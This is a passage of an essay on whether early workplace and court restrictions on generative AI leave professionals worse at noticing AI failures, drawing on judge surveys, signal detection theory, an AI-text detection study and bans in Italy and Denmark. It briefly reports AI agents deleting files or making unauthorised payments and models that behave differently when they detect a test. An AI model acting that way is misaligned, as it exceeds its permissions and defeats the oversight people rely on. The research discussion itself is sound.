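# How early restrictions on AI use affect professionals' ability to spot AI failures

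## The rules, the worry and the argument behind it

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. After ChatGPT brought it into ordinary offices in late 2022, many employers and courts limited its use. Apple, Samsung and Goldman Sachs started with bans, according to The Decoder, and from May 2023 US judges began to issue orders about AI in the papers that lawyers file with them. These rules were mostly a response to concerns about accuracy and confidential information. As a side effect, they may have left professionals who spent two years away from AI worse at noticing when it is wrong, and much AI policy now relies on professionals to notice.

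Law clerks in the US federal courts make a convenient example, because they do one job under very different rules. A clerk researches and drafts for a judge, and each judge decides what the clerks may use. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, put the question to a random sample of judges. About a third permit AI in their chambers, 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy. (Only 112 of the 502 judges they approached replied, so these figures are rough.)

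Suppose two clerks start in the same month, one under a judge who prohibits AI and one under a judge who permits it. For two years the first does all the research and summarising by hand. The second tries AI for both tasks, checks the results, and sometimes finds mistakes. The courts then buy an AI system that summarises case files, and both clerks are told to check each summary before it reaches the judge. The first clerk may miss more errors, having never seen such a system fail, or may be the better checker after two years of reading the files unaided.

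Two real judges faced a similar choice in 2025, after AI-assisted errors got into their published rulings. Judge Julien Neals explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research in breach of chambers policy, which prohibits generative AI in researching or drafting opinions. The policy had been verbal, and FedScoop reports that he has since put it in writing. Judge Henry Wingate (2025), whose law clerk had used an AI tool called Perplexity to help draft an order, added checks but did not announce a ban in his letter. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each case it cites.

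### What goes wrong, and who has to notice

Most of these tools run on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text which words tend to follow which. In *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) explained to judges that the model picks likely words. Its output is often true because true statements are common in the text it learned from, but nothing in the process separates fact from fiction. When asked for a Tennessee case about a noisy dog, the 2023 version of ChatGPT gave a real decision, but it was a Texas case about medical malpractice.

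An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little direction from a person, using tools such as a browser or a file system. It can make mistakes in what it does as well as in what it says. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) mentions agents that silently delete files or make unauthorised payments, and notes that agents generate intermediate steps faster than anyone can properly review them.

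An AI failure is an output or action of an AI system that is wrong or unsuitable for the task, whether or not anyone notices. A failure mode is a recurring kind of AI failure. The best known is hallucination, which *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) defines as a system making false or misleading claims "as if they were facts".

Some failures come to light without any effort from the person who used the tool. In the episode that set off the first court orders, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief, and a New York court demanded an explanation because six of the decisions it cited did not seem to exist. The lawyer had not caught the problem, but this kind of failure is visible because sooner or later someone looks for the cases and cannot find them. A silent failure produces no error message, failed test or other outside signal. One judge told Jaitley et al. that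 a colleague's AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified. A summary like that reads well, so to catch the error, someone has to know the transcript, or know that summaries sometimes contain invented people and go back to check.

Whether a professional notices an AI failure depends partly on who else is checking. Another judge in the survey, who has several thousand cases open, admitted they would probably not notice invented citations unless opposing counsel pointed them out.

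Human oversight is the practice of having people monitor an AI system, check its output and step in when it errs. The European Union's AI Act requires it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers under the Act must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs and override them. They must also stay alert to automation bias, which means giving automated advice more weight than the evidence supports. In practice, a lawyer oversees AI by reading its output and deciding how much of it to verify. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* addresses how much review is necessary, but a lawyer can't easily judge that without some idea of where the tool tends to fail. Yeary (2026) describes an order in which a California magistrate judge tells parties to use AI only with "knowledge, and understanding of the limitations and risks". Lawyers who have never used such a tool have to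 gain that understanding some other way.

### Four kinds of restrictive rule

A restrictive rule is a ban, approval requirement or official discouragement that reduces how much practitioners use AI. Brescia (2024) arranged US federal court orders on AI from simple warnings to outright prohibition, and noted that the overwhelming majority of federal judges had issued no order. Court and employer rules can be grouped more broadly into four kinds: a full ban, approved tools only, use with disclosure, and informal discouragement.

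Some seemingly full bans on AI have exceptions. Judge Newman of the Southern District of Ohio prohibits using any AI to prepare a filing, with penalties up to dismissal of the lawsuit, but Yeary notes exceptions for legal and internet search engines and for Microsoft's office software. One of the judges who told Jaitley and colleagues that they formally prohibit AI lets clerks do legal research with the AI in Westlaw, a standard legal database.

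So there is no sharp line between banning AI and allowing only approved tools. In the Western District of North Carolina, lawyers must certify that they used no AI in their research apart from what is embedded in traditional legal research tools. How restrictive such a rule is depends on which tools are approved, and if none are, it is a ban in practice. One federal judge who permits AI said that the approved tools in the judiciary "are basically nil".

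Disclosure rules let lawyers use AI if they declare it and, usually, certify that a person has checked the result. Courts are still adopting these rules. *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California, announced one that took effect on 1 January 2026. Maura Grossman, one of three people who wrote to judges about disclosure in 2023, told Law360 that lawyers who have to save every prompt are more likely to conclude, "Just don't use it." If she is right, disclosure rules should count as restrictions even though they don't formally forbid AI use. At least one judge has since dropped his disclosure order as unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

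Informal discouragement is the hardest kind of restriction to count. MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* describes unwritten court policies that amount to "don't ask, don't tell". Jaitley and colleagues concede that their survey option "discouraged but not formally prohibited" was ambiguous, and some judges who chose it then described uses they allow.

Full bans on AI are now uncommon. Ropes & Gray's tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, tags 5 entries as prohibiting AI, 145 as requiring disclosure or verification and 357 as suggesting caution. In Germany, ZEW's *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI* (2026), a survey of about 1,500 firms by an economic research institute, found bans at 4% of firms in the information economy and 8% in manufacturing. In the same sectors, 22% and 39% tolerate AI without clear guidelines. In the United States,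 fewer than one in ten workers who use AI for their jobs say their employer actively discourages it, according to PYMNTS's *Employers Encourage AI at Work, With or Without Guardrails*, though this sample excludes anyone whom a ban keeps from using AI. Some courts could still adopt bans: the Texas Supreme Court planned to discuss a complete ban in legal proceedings, but the Illinois Supreme Court expressly permits AI, according to the UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). The worry about lost practice therefore applies most to people who spent the first years under a ban, and to those whom softer rules still discourage from using AI.

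### Forbidding contact and forbidding consequences

Whether a rule lets practitioners see AI output matters more for learning than which of the four kinds it is. A rule of any kind can forbid all contact with AI, or it can let practitioners try AI and look at its output but forbid them to file it, sign it or base a decision on it.

The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 leans towards limiting the consequences of AI use rather than the use itself. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that the guidance is meant to allow "use of and experimentation with AI tools", but cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI and recommends that users independently verify everything it produces. A judge who lets clerks explore a question with AI but insists that they write every opinion themselves takes the same approach. Neals's policy instead limits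 use, at least for research and drafting.

Many real rules are harder to classify. A court order in western North Carolina covers only what is filed with the court, so a lawyer there could in principle practise with a chatbot on an old, closed case. But lawyers mostly learn on live work, and Law360 predicted in its report on the order that they would have a "tougher time experimenting". Other rules allow AI use that isn't very useful as practice. One judge prohibits AI for casework but is happy for staff to use it for a birthday poem, which probably teaches them little about spotting invented witnesses.

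The worry applies mainly to rules that keep professionals from any contact with AI. If a rule only stops AI output from having real consequences, professionals can still watch AI fail, and the failures do less harm.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the argument against early restriction runs as follows.

1. Restrictive rules reduce useful contact with AI failures.
2. Spotting AI failures depends on knowledge that instruction alone does not give.
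3. Contact builds that knowledge, and does not merely build complacency (checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants).
4. The knowledge still applies when the models change.
5. Oversight of AI depends on many practitioners having it.

If all five hold, professionals who spent the early years under restrictive rules will be worse at noticing AI failures, and oversight that relies on them will be weaker.

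The word "useful" matters in the premise about contact, because people under a ban may still use AI at home or secretly at work, and people without one may use it daily and never discover that it misled them. The premise is plausible enough that some researchers build it into their methods. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) studied how office workers learn to use AI. They excluded anyone whose employer prohibits it, reasoning that a prohibition might limit the learning resources available to them. This was a recruiting precaution, and they did not test whether prohibitions have that effect.

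The argument depends heavily on the claim about instruction. If an afternoon's course on common errors could bring the barred clerk level with the other one, two years of restriction would have done almost no harm. Defenders of the argument reply that the relevant knowledge is partly tacit, meaning that a person can use it without being able to explain it fully as rules for others. Artigliere and Losey (2025) take this position in *The Future Is Now*, telling lawyers that hands-on use is the most effective way to really understand the technology.

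A judge writing in Law360's *Judges On AI* values everyday tasks such as planning travel as a low-stakes way to learn what the technology does well and badly. Another, in the survey of federal judges, uses AI occasionally, partly in the hope of getting better at recognising AI-written submissions. But a long run of good answers can also persuade a person to stop checking, so hands-on use might make people complacent. The argument holds only if what people learn about AI's failures outweighs that complacency.

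AI models also change quickly, so what users learn from experience could go stale. An engineer quoted in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) complained that guidelines written for one version of a model can suddenly stop fitting when the company switches to the next. The International AI Safety Report, as summarised in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), found that hallucinations have become less common but new problems have appeared, including models that can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. Someone who learned in 2023 to look for fake citations may now be looking for the wrong failures. The argument holds only if experience also teaches something more general, perhaps a sense of which claims to double-check.

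The last premise makes a fact about individuals matter for policy. It assumes distributed oversight, meaning that the job of checking AI falls to many practitioners instead of one central body. If a small team of specialists could catch the failures that matter before a tool reached the clerks, the clerks' own skill would be much less important.

No study appears to have assigned early restrictions on AI use at random and later compared how many errors each group caught. Readers therefore have to judge each premise of the argument separately, using indirect evidence.

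### The case for restriction

Defenders of restriction can argue that it protects litigants. Court rulings bind people, so a clerk who learns about hallucination by putting one into a ruling harms a litigant. A ban also doesn't have to be permanent. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk of the Northern District of Texas, whose order Yeary quotes, considers current AI platforms unfit for legal briefing because they invent citations and may be biased, but he invites any party who thinks a platform is accurate enough to ask permission to use it and explain why. A judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues bars generative AI from chambers while other judges test it, and describes the plan as learning from "other people's mistakes". If that works, everyone else can learn from the few who use AI, and the premise that instruction is not enough is false.

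The second half of the case concerns domain skill, meaning competence in the profession's own work. A clerk must be able to read precedents to notice when an AI-written memo gets one wrong, and that ability takes practice which AI can easily displace. Judges and clerks "need a diet of research and analysis", as one respondent put it. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) similarly argues that software engineers learn to verify work by struggling and failing at it themselves, and that AI takes those failures away. Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that extended use of AI wears down the capacities that oversight requires, even in people who already had them. They favour regular unaided practice and better-designed systems over bans, but a defender of bans can use the same argument.

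Both camps think people learn to check work by seeing failures, but they disagree about whether people learn this from the AI's failures or their own. The two kinds of experience may also help people catch different errors, which would make the two clerks hard to rank. The clerk who used AI might think to check whether a witness actually testified, but accept a subtly wrong reading of a statute that the clerk who worked by hand would have questioned.

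## What tacit knowledge of AI failures is

If an afternoon's course can't bring a clerk who was barred from using AI up to the level of one who used it, the second clerk must know something the course doesn't teach. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave such knowledge its usual name, tacit knowledge. He began *The Tacit Dimension* (1967) with the observation that "we can know more than we can tell", and used the example of recognizing a face. People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually can't explain how, so a written description is a poor substitute for having met the person.

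Similarly, someone who has watched language models fail many times might read a summary and sense that one paragraph needs checking, without having a rule that a colleague could use to find it. The case against early restriction depends on this sense being hard to write down, because otherwise a memo could replace it. Polanyi's slogan doesn't settle whether this is so. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work on the subject, notes that the slogan could mean either that people cannot tell everything at once or that they can never tell some of it.

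### Why people leave knowledge unwritten

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what makes it tacit. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", such as because somebody is keeping a secret or an expert doesn't realise what a learner needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge has to do with how human bodies and brains work. A cyclist balances without following a formula, although Polanyi wrote one down and a robot with quick enough reactions might use it to ride. Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group with shared standards. In Collins's example of the master baker, machines can take over much of the baking but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

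Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do so for collective tacit knowledge. All three feel the same to learners, because they acquire each by spending time with someone who already has it.

For his best-known case study, he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying in the 1970s to copy a new laser design already working in the United States. No scientist managed it from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all talked to people with the missing knowledge, some of which those people didn't know they had. For example, one of the wires had to be short, and early builders got this right by copying existing lasers, without knowing that the length mattered.

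*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* doubts that the short wire is a case of knowledge, since nobody was responding to its length. The same doubt applies to a clerk who opens the transcript every time because the previous clerk did. The clerk will catch invented witnesses, but only out of habit, and may drop the habit in a busy month. For the argument about restriction, tacit knowledge has to mean that a person reacts differently to faulty and sound output, even if they can't say why.

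### Which kind a checker of AI needs

Much of what practised users know about AI failures is probably relational, meaning that they could put it into words but often haven't. The federal judge who described a summary with an invented witness explained one kind of failure in a single sentence, and any clerk who hears it knows to look for that failure. A clerk barred from AI could learn a lot of this from a colleague who has been using it, but a ban across the whole office would leave no such colleague to learn from.

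Collective tacit knowledge also matters, because AI failures include output that is unsuitable for the task, and suitability depends on a profession's standards. Whether a summary that leaves out a minor witness has failed depends on what the judge wants it for. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, face the same issue with unfair output, since someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can measure how well overseers detect unfairness. But a clerk learns the standards of a judge's chambers by working there, with or without AI, so restricting AI use does little harm to this kind of knowledge, which is part of domain skill.

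That leaves something closer to Collins's somatic knowledge, the ability to recognize output that is off, learned from many examples. The argument most needs evidence about this ability, since neither a memo nor ordinary professional work would teach it.

A person with tacit knowledge of AI failures would have a sense of where a particular kind of system tends to go wrong in a particular kind of document. This would differ from having memorised a list of failure modes, which a clerk might recite perfectly in a test and still not think of when reading a plausible summary. It would also go beyond general AI literacy. Knowing that a language model picks likely words is useful, but it applies equally to every sentence the model writes, so it doesn't help anyone choose which sentence to check. Domain skill is different too, because it lets a clerk see that a memo misreads a precedent regardless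 of who or what wrote the memo.

### Why distrust is not skill

Distrust of AI can be mistaken for tacit knowledge of its failures, because distrustful people do catch errors. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the theory for any task in which a person must tell two kinds of thing apart. When a clerk checks AI summaries, the hit rate is the share of faulty summaries that the clerk flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound summaries that the clerk flags.

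The theory assumes that each summary strikes the clerk as more or less suspicious, and that the clerk raises an alarm when the suspicion passes some threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion produces more hits and more false alarms together. The only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms at once is to become better at telling faulty from sound, and the measure of that ability is sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

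d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, counted in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell the two kinds apart. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions by language models, gives the matching formula for the criterion:

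c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A negative c means a person who is quick to raise the alarm, and a positive c means a reluctant one.

Suppose 20 summaries in a batch of 1,000 are faulty. A clerk who distrusts AI but doesn't know where it fails flags 90% of the summaries, faulty and sound alike. This clerk catches 18 of the 20 faulty summaries but also flags 882 sound ones, for a d′ of 0. A second clerk flags 70% of the faulty summaries and 10% of the sound ones, or 14 faulty and 98 sound, for a d′ of about 1.8. Comparing only hit rates would favor the first clerk, even though only the second can distinguish faulty summaries from sound ones.

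With enough time, they might be right. If clerks respond to each flag by opening the transcript and comparing, the first clerk has 900 transcripts to open and could find 18 errors, four more than the second. Judge Wingate's rule that staff attach a printed copy of every cited case relies on the same blanket checking. So distrust can substitute for skill when each check takes little effort and the volume is low, but not for the judge with several thousand open cases, who has to choose what to look at.

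(These numbers are only as good as the theory's assumptions. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both kinds of item, with the same spread, and simple yes-or-no tasks can't show whether it does.)

Many apparent improvements in judgement are really shifts in the criterion. In research that Stanislaw and Todorov describe, different instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell the guilty from the innocent. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models judging whether texts were written by AI. Telling the models that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, often made them much more likely to answer "AI", but their sensitivity (d′) changed by only 0.14 on average. Because this result comes from models, it is at most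 a hint about people.

There is better evidence about people from Bad News, an online game that teaches players to recognise misinformation by having them spread it. Early evaluations reported success because players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, report that when two of them reanalysed the data, players in all but two cases had become more sceptical of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false. One of the exceptions, a study in India, had shown all participants one set of headlines before the game and a second set after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for half of their 150 Indian participants and found that the game changed neither scepticism nor the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Some other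 recent trials found small improvements in that ability.

A warning about AI could easily work the way the game mostly did. It might make a clerk flag more summaries, whether or not they contain errors, and an employer who counted only the errors caught would conclude that the clerk had learned to spot them.

### Frequent users who recognise AI writing

The clearest sign that people with more exposure to AI are better at distinguishing its output from human work comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers hired nine people to read non-fiction articles and decide whether a human or an AI had written each one. The human articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and a model wrote a counterpart to each from the same headline. The readers gave a verdict, a confidence rating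 from 1 to 5 and a paragraph explaining their decision. They never learned which answers were right.

Four of the readers had rarely or never used language models for writing. In the first batch of 60 articles, they caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 51.7% of the human ones. That is a d′ of about 0.13, close to guessing. The other five, whom Russell and colleagues call experts, used language models often for writing and editing. They caught 92.7% with 4.0% false alarms, a d′ of about 3.2. (These are the figures in the paper's summary table. Its text gives false alarm rates of 52.5% and 3.3%, which would barely change the result.)

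The experts were better at spotting AI even though they were, if anything, slightly less inclined to label a text as AI (their criterion works out at about 0.15, compared with −0.11 for the non-experts), so distrust doesn't explain the gap. The non-experts treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words the models overused. The non-experts also expected humans to write more correct grammar than AI, when the opposite is true.

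They were also confident, averaging 4.03 against the experts' 4.39, so an office could not identify its weak checkers by asking people how confident they feel.

The non-experts' poor scores are typical. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether AI had written personal profiles and got 50–52% right. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers could not tell AI-written news from human-written news either. Their accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items, then fell after about 30 as they increasingly answered "fake" to everything, apparently because they were tired and defaulted to distrust.

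Russell and colleagues then gave their five experts four more batches, each with a new difficulty. The table shows the percentage of AI articles caught, with false alarms in brackets. Pangram is a commercial AI detector, and the version used here was trained on text altered to seem human.

| Articles written by | Majority of the five experts | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Pangram | GPT-4o as detector, no guidebook | GPT-4o as detector, with guidebook |
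|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 (0) | 96.7 (3.3) | 96.7 (0) | 86.7 (6.7) | 90 (6.7) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (10) | 100 (10) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 80 (30) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (13.3) | 93.3 (6.7) | 100 (3.3) | 93.3 (10) | 96.7 (10) |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 86.7 (10) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (10) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (6.7) | 100 (13.3) |
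| o1-Pro | 96.7 (0) | 96.7 (6.7) | 90 (10) | 16.7 (0) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) | 56.7 (3.3) | 80 (6.7) |
| o1-Pro, altered to seem human | 100 (0) | 90 (23.3) | 86.7 (10) | 0 (3.3) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 96.7 (10) | 6.7 (3.3) | 3.3 (3.3) |

Most of the skill carried over to models the experts hadn't used. Four experts had no experience with Claude, and three of them caught at least 96.7% of its articles. The exception was Expert 2, who relied heavily on a mental list of AI words and didn't know which words Claude overuses.

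Expert 3 did worse on o1-Pro, a newer model released during the study. This reader had caught at least 86.7% in each earlier batch, but caught only 5 of the 30 o1-Pro articles and none of the altered ones. The model used contractions and slang, and Expert 3 took informality as proof of a human author. Software detectors have a similar weakness. According to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), they pick up patterns specific to their training texts and do much worse on text from a different model.

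This is mixed evidence for the premise that knowledge survives a change of model. The experts' performance as a group barely fell, because they looked at different things. One noticed that the models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, another looked for quotations that sounded unnatural, and whoever was wrong could be outvoted. But a professional checking AI output alone has no one to outvote their mistakes, and Expert 3 could not have learned from the task that the old clues had stopped working. The evidence is also limited to models from 2024.

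### What the experts could write down

Before the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 to list the clues they used, and combined the lists into a guidebook. They gave the guidebook to o1-Pro with instructions to write articles that would fool anyone following it, and to GPT-4o to help it with detection.

The guidebook raised GPT-4o's detection rate on ordinary o1-Pro articles from 56.7% to 80%. It did not help on the altered articles, where GPT-4o caught 6.7% without it and 3.3% with it. The experts' majority vote caught all of the altered articles. Either most of what the experts used on those articles was not in the guidebook, or GPT-4o could not apply it.

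This is reasonable evidence that the skill is partly tacit, but it has weaknesses. The altered articles were a hard test for the guidebook in particular, because o1-Pro had written them to avoid the clues in it. Also, a model rather than a person used the guidebook. When the researchers tried o1 in the same role, the guidebook made it worse even on ordinary o1-Pro articles, which suggests that some models are poor at using such advice. A better test would give the guidebook to the non-experts, which Russell and colleagues did not try.

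The experts could also say more than they had put in their lists. When they looked at the altered articles, they noticed that people's names came with titles such as "Dr." far more often than in human writing. Only 2.6% of their explanations mention anything in the catch-all category that includes hunches, as when one expert wrote that an article "feels slightly artificial" but could not find clear clues. So it seems that people can put most of this knowledge into words when they have an example in front of them, but have trouble listing it in advance. In Collins's terms, a good part of it may be relational after all, and more patient interviewing might have produced a longer guidebook.

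Pangram caught 96.7% of the altered articles, and its base version, without the special training, caught 90%. It learned from examples of text, not from a list of the experts' clues. Collins treats a skill as less tacit once a machine can do the job. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a machine's success elsewhere doesn't change what a person knows. For training people, the objection seems right, because Pangram gives a beginner no rule to follow. But Pangram's success does suggest that the examples contain the necessary information. If people can learn from them too, a few hundred articles with the right answers attached might teach a beginner faster than years of everyday use, in which nobody marks the output as right or wrong. That would count against bans on looking at AI output, but much less against bans on using it for real work.

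### From recognising AI to noticing that it is wrong

The study is small, and the entry test that Russell and colleagues used to choose most of their experts inflates the headline result of 92.7%. Only one of their first five readers did well, a freelance editor who used AI every day. They then recruited ten more people with a professional background in writing or editing who often used language models and had edited their output. All ten took a trial of five articles that most of the first group had got wrong. Five passed, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the full batch and joined the study as experts.

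The later batches are a fairer test because nobody was selected on them. On the Claude articles, the five experts averaged 94% hits and 10% false alarms, which is still a d′ of about 2.8. So these people do have the ability, but how they acquired it is less certain. Six of the ten recruits fell short despite using AI often (though the trial was hard, and five articles is a short test), so using AI a lot for writing doesn't reliably produce this level of skill. People who are already good at noticing style may also be more likely to get work editing AI text.

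Three of the four non-experts had jobs that involved writing or editing but still did no better than chance, so domain skill alone was not enough. The fourth used AI daily, but not for writing. If exposure to AI does teach people to recognise AI text, they probably need exposure to the kind of output they will later judge.

The larger gap is between recognising AI writing and noticing an AI failure. A clerk with a summary from the court's own AI system already knows that AI wrote it and needs to know whether it is true. The experts' most common clues, vocabulary and sentence structure, don't help with that, since a model can use "testament" and "crucial" in an accurate paragraph. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in only 7.2% of their explanations, and Russell and colleagues did not study it. A similar experiment on errors would mix accurate summaries with ones where the researchers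 had planted errors, and would compare d′ between people with and without experience of AI.

One expert did catch a factual error, in an article about figure skating that said the backflip is also called the "quad axel". The expert objected that the article had said this with "customary AI confidence". Experience with AI may have made the expert suspicious of the confident tone, but they needed some knowledge of skating to see the mistake.

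## How restriction changes the failures people meet

The argument's first premise is that restrictive rules reduce useful contact with AI failures. Whether they do depends on how people respond. A professional under a ban can obey it, use AI in secret, or wait and start once the ban ends.

People who obey the restrictions meet no AI failures in their own work, though they may still see some at home or in documents that others send them. Hidden use, meaning AI use at work that people conceal from their employer or that breaks its rules, still exposes them to failures but makes those failures hard to discuss. People who wait to use AI learn from later models, which fail less often and in different ways.

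### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the block about four weeks later. This is the closest thing to an experiment on AI bans, because everyone in one country lost access at once for reasons unrelated to their performance at work. Economists compared Italian software developers with developers in nearby countries, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

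*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed more than 36,000 users for four working days on each side of the block and found no significant effect on overall output. It replaces a smaller paper by the same economists, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block, so the 50% figure should not be relied on. That figure came from a single measure, the chance that a developer published a finished release, and covered only users who listed an employer or other organisation.

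Evasion may be part of the reason. Searches in Italy for virtual private networks, which can hide the country a user is connecting from, jumped on the first working day of the block. Use of a hard-to-detect route into Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher that week. Developers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. But Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies forbid such workarounds on company machines, so people may have evaded the block mostly at home.

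Less experienced developers briefly did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been giving them faulty code that they were slow to recognise, although the economists concede that it may simply have distracted them. If the first explanation is right, these developers encountered many AI failures before the block but got little use from the experience.

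Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that a few days is too short a window for software, which people build in cycles of writing, testing and feedback. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Productivity fell by 6.4% when Italians lost access, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Knowledge sharing rose by 9.6% once access returned. (They also checked whether evasion or a switch to other AI tools could have distorted these results, and concluded that it probably had not.)

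The knowledge-sharing result matters most here because the measure combines code reviews, project discussions and newly opened issues, which include bug reports. People find faults in each other's work through these activities, so a ban might reduce shared scrutiny as well as individual practice. But the measure covers all code, whether written by people or AI, and Bonabi and colleagues did not test whether anyone became better or worse at finding errors. They call the use of new languages "skill acquisition", but a developer can get ChatGPT to write in a language without learning much of it.

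### Employer bans and their reversal

An employer's ban is harder to evade than a national block, since the employer can monitor office computers and dismiss people. Samsung imposed its ban in 2023 after finding that staff had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Canadian HR Reporter's *Should Canadian employers ban BYOAI?* lists Amazon and several large banks among the other firms that banned ChatGPT after data leaks.

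The best data on the effects of such rules come from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 people in 11 occupations between November 2023 and January 2024. They found that 41% had used ChatGPT for work, ranging from 12% of financial advisers to 65% of marketing professionals. Workers named employer restrictions and a need for training as the main barriers to using it. Even among those who believed ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only about 23% planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks.

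A year later, most of the bans were gone. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports a survey in which only about 6% of workers said their employer prohibited AI chatbots, while 43% said their employer encouraged them. Bans remained in some jobs that involve sensitive data or need high factual accuracy, such as financial advice and law. So for many Danish workers, an early ban delayed access by perhaps a year or two.

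Workers whose employers encouraged chatbots used them much more. Of these workers, 83% had used one for work and 21% did so daily, compared with 47% and 8% of workers without encouragement. This comparison can't isolate the effect of a ban, because the group without encouragement mixes workers under a ban with workers whose employers allow chatbots or have no policy. Employers who encourage AI may also have staff who are keener to use it, although the economists compared people of similar age, experience and occupation.

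Humlum and Vestergaard also found that otherwise similar firms had very different policies for the same kind of worker. A firm's age, size, productivity and other observable traits explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. That would make Denmark a good place to run the missing test. Researchers could give the same AI output, with deliberately planted errors, to workers in one occupation whose employers had different rules in 2023.

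### Who obeys

A ban reduces some people's contact with AI more than others'. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, asked 595 students at a Norwegian business school to imagine taking an eight-week course. A randomly chosen half read that the professor explicitly allowed ChatGPT during coursework, and the rest read that the professor forbade it. The table shows how many said they were likely or very likely to use ChatGPT.

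| | ChatGPT allowed | ChatGPT forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 87.3% | 66.7% |
| Women | 82.8% | 45.6% |

The ban deterred about a quarter of the men who would otherwise have used ChatGPT, and nearly half of the women. It had the strongest effect on women with the highest admission grades, while its effect on men varied little with grades. If professionals behave the same way, a ban takes practice away from some of the most able and careful people, whom an employer might particularly want to check AI output. When the ban ended, the people with AI experience would then disproportionately be those who had ignored it.

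These were answers about an imaginary course, and only 55% of the students gave a usable admission grade. In Denmark, among workers who reported a barrier to using ChatGPT, men were more likely than women to name employer restrictions, while women most often named a lack of training, according to Chicago Booth. This need not contradict the Norwegian result. People notice a rule as a barrier when they want to do what it forbids, and Danish women were already 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. Still, lifting a ban may not close the gap if the people who obeyed it also want training before they start.

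The Norwegian survey also gives the premise some direct support. In it, 28% of women said they had received inaccurate or misleading information from ChatGPT, and the figure was 15 points higher for men, who used it more. Having received bad information "many times" was one of the best predictors of being a regular user. People who use AI more seem to notice more failures, at least in total.

### What hidden use leaves out

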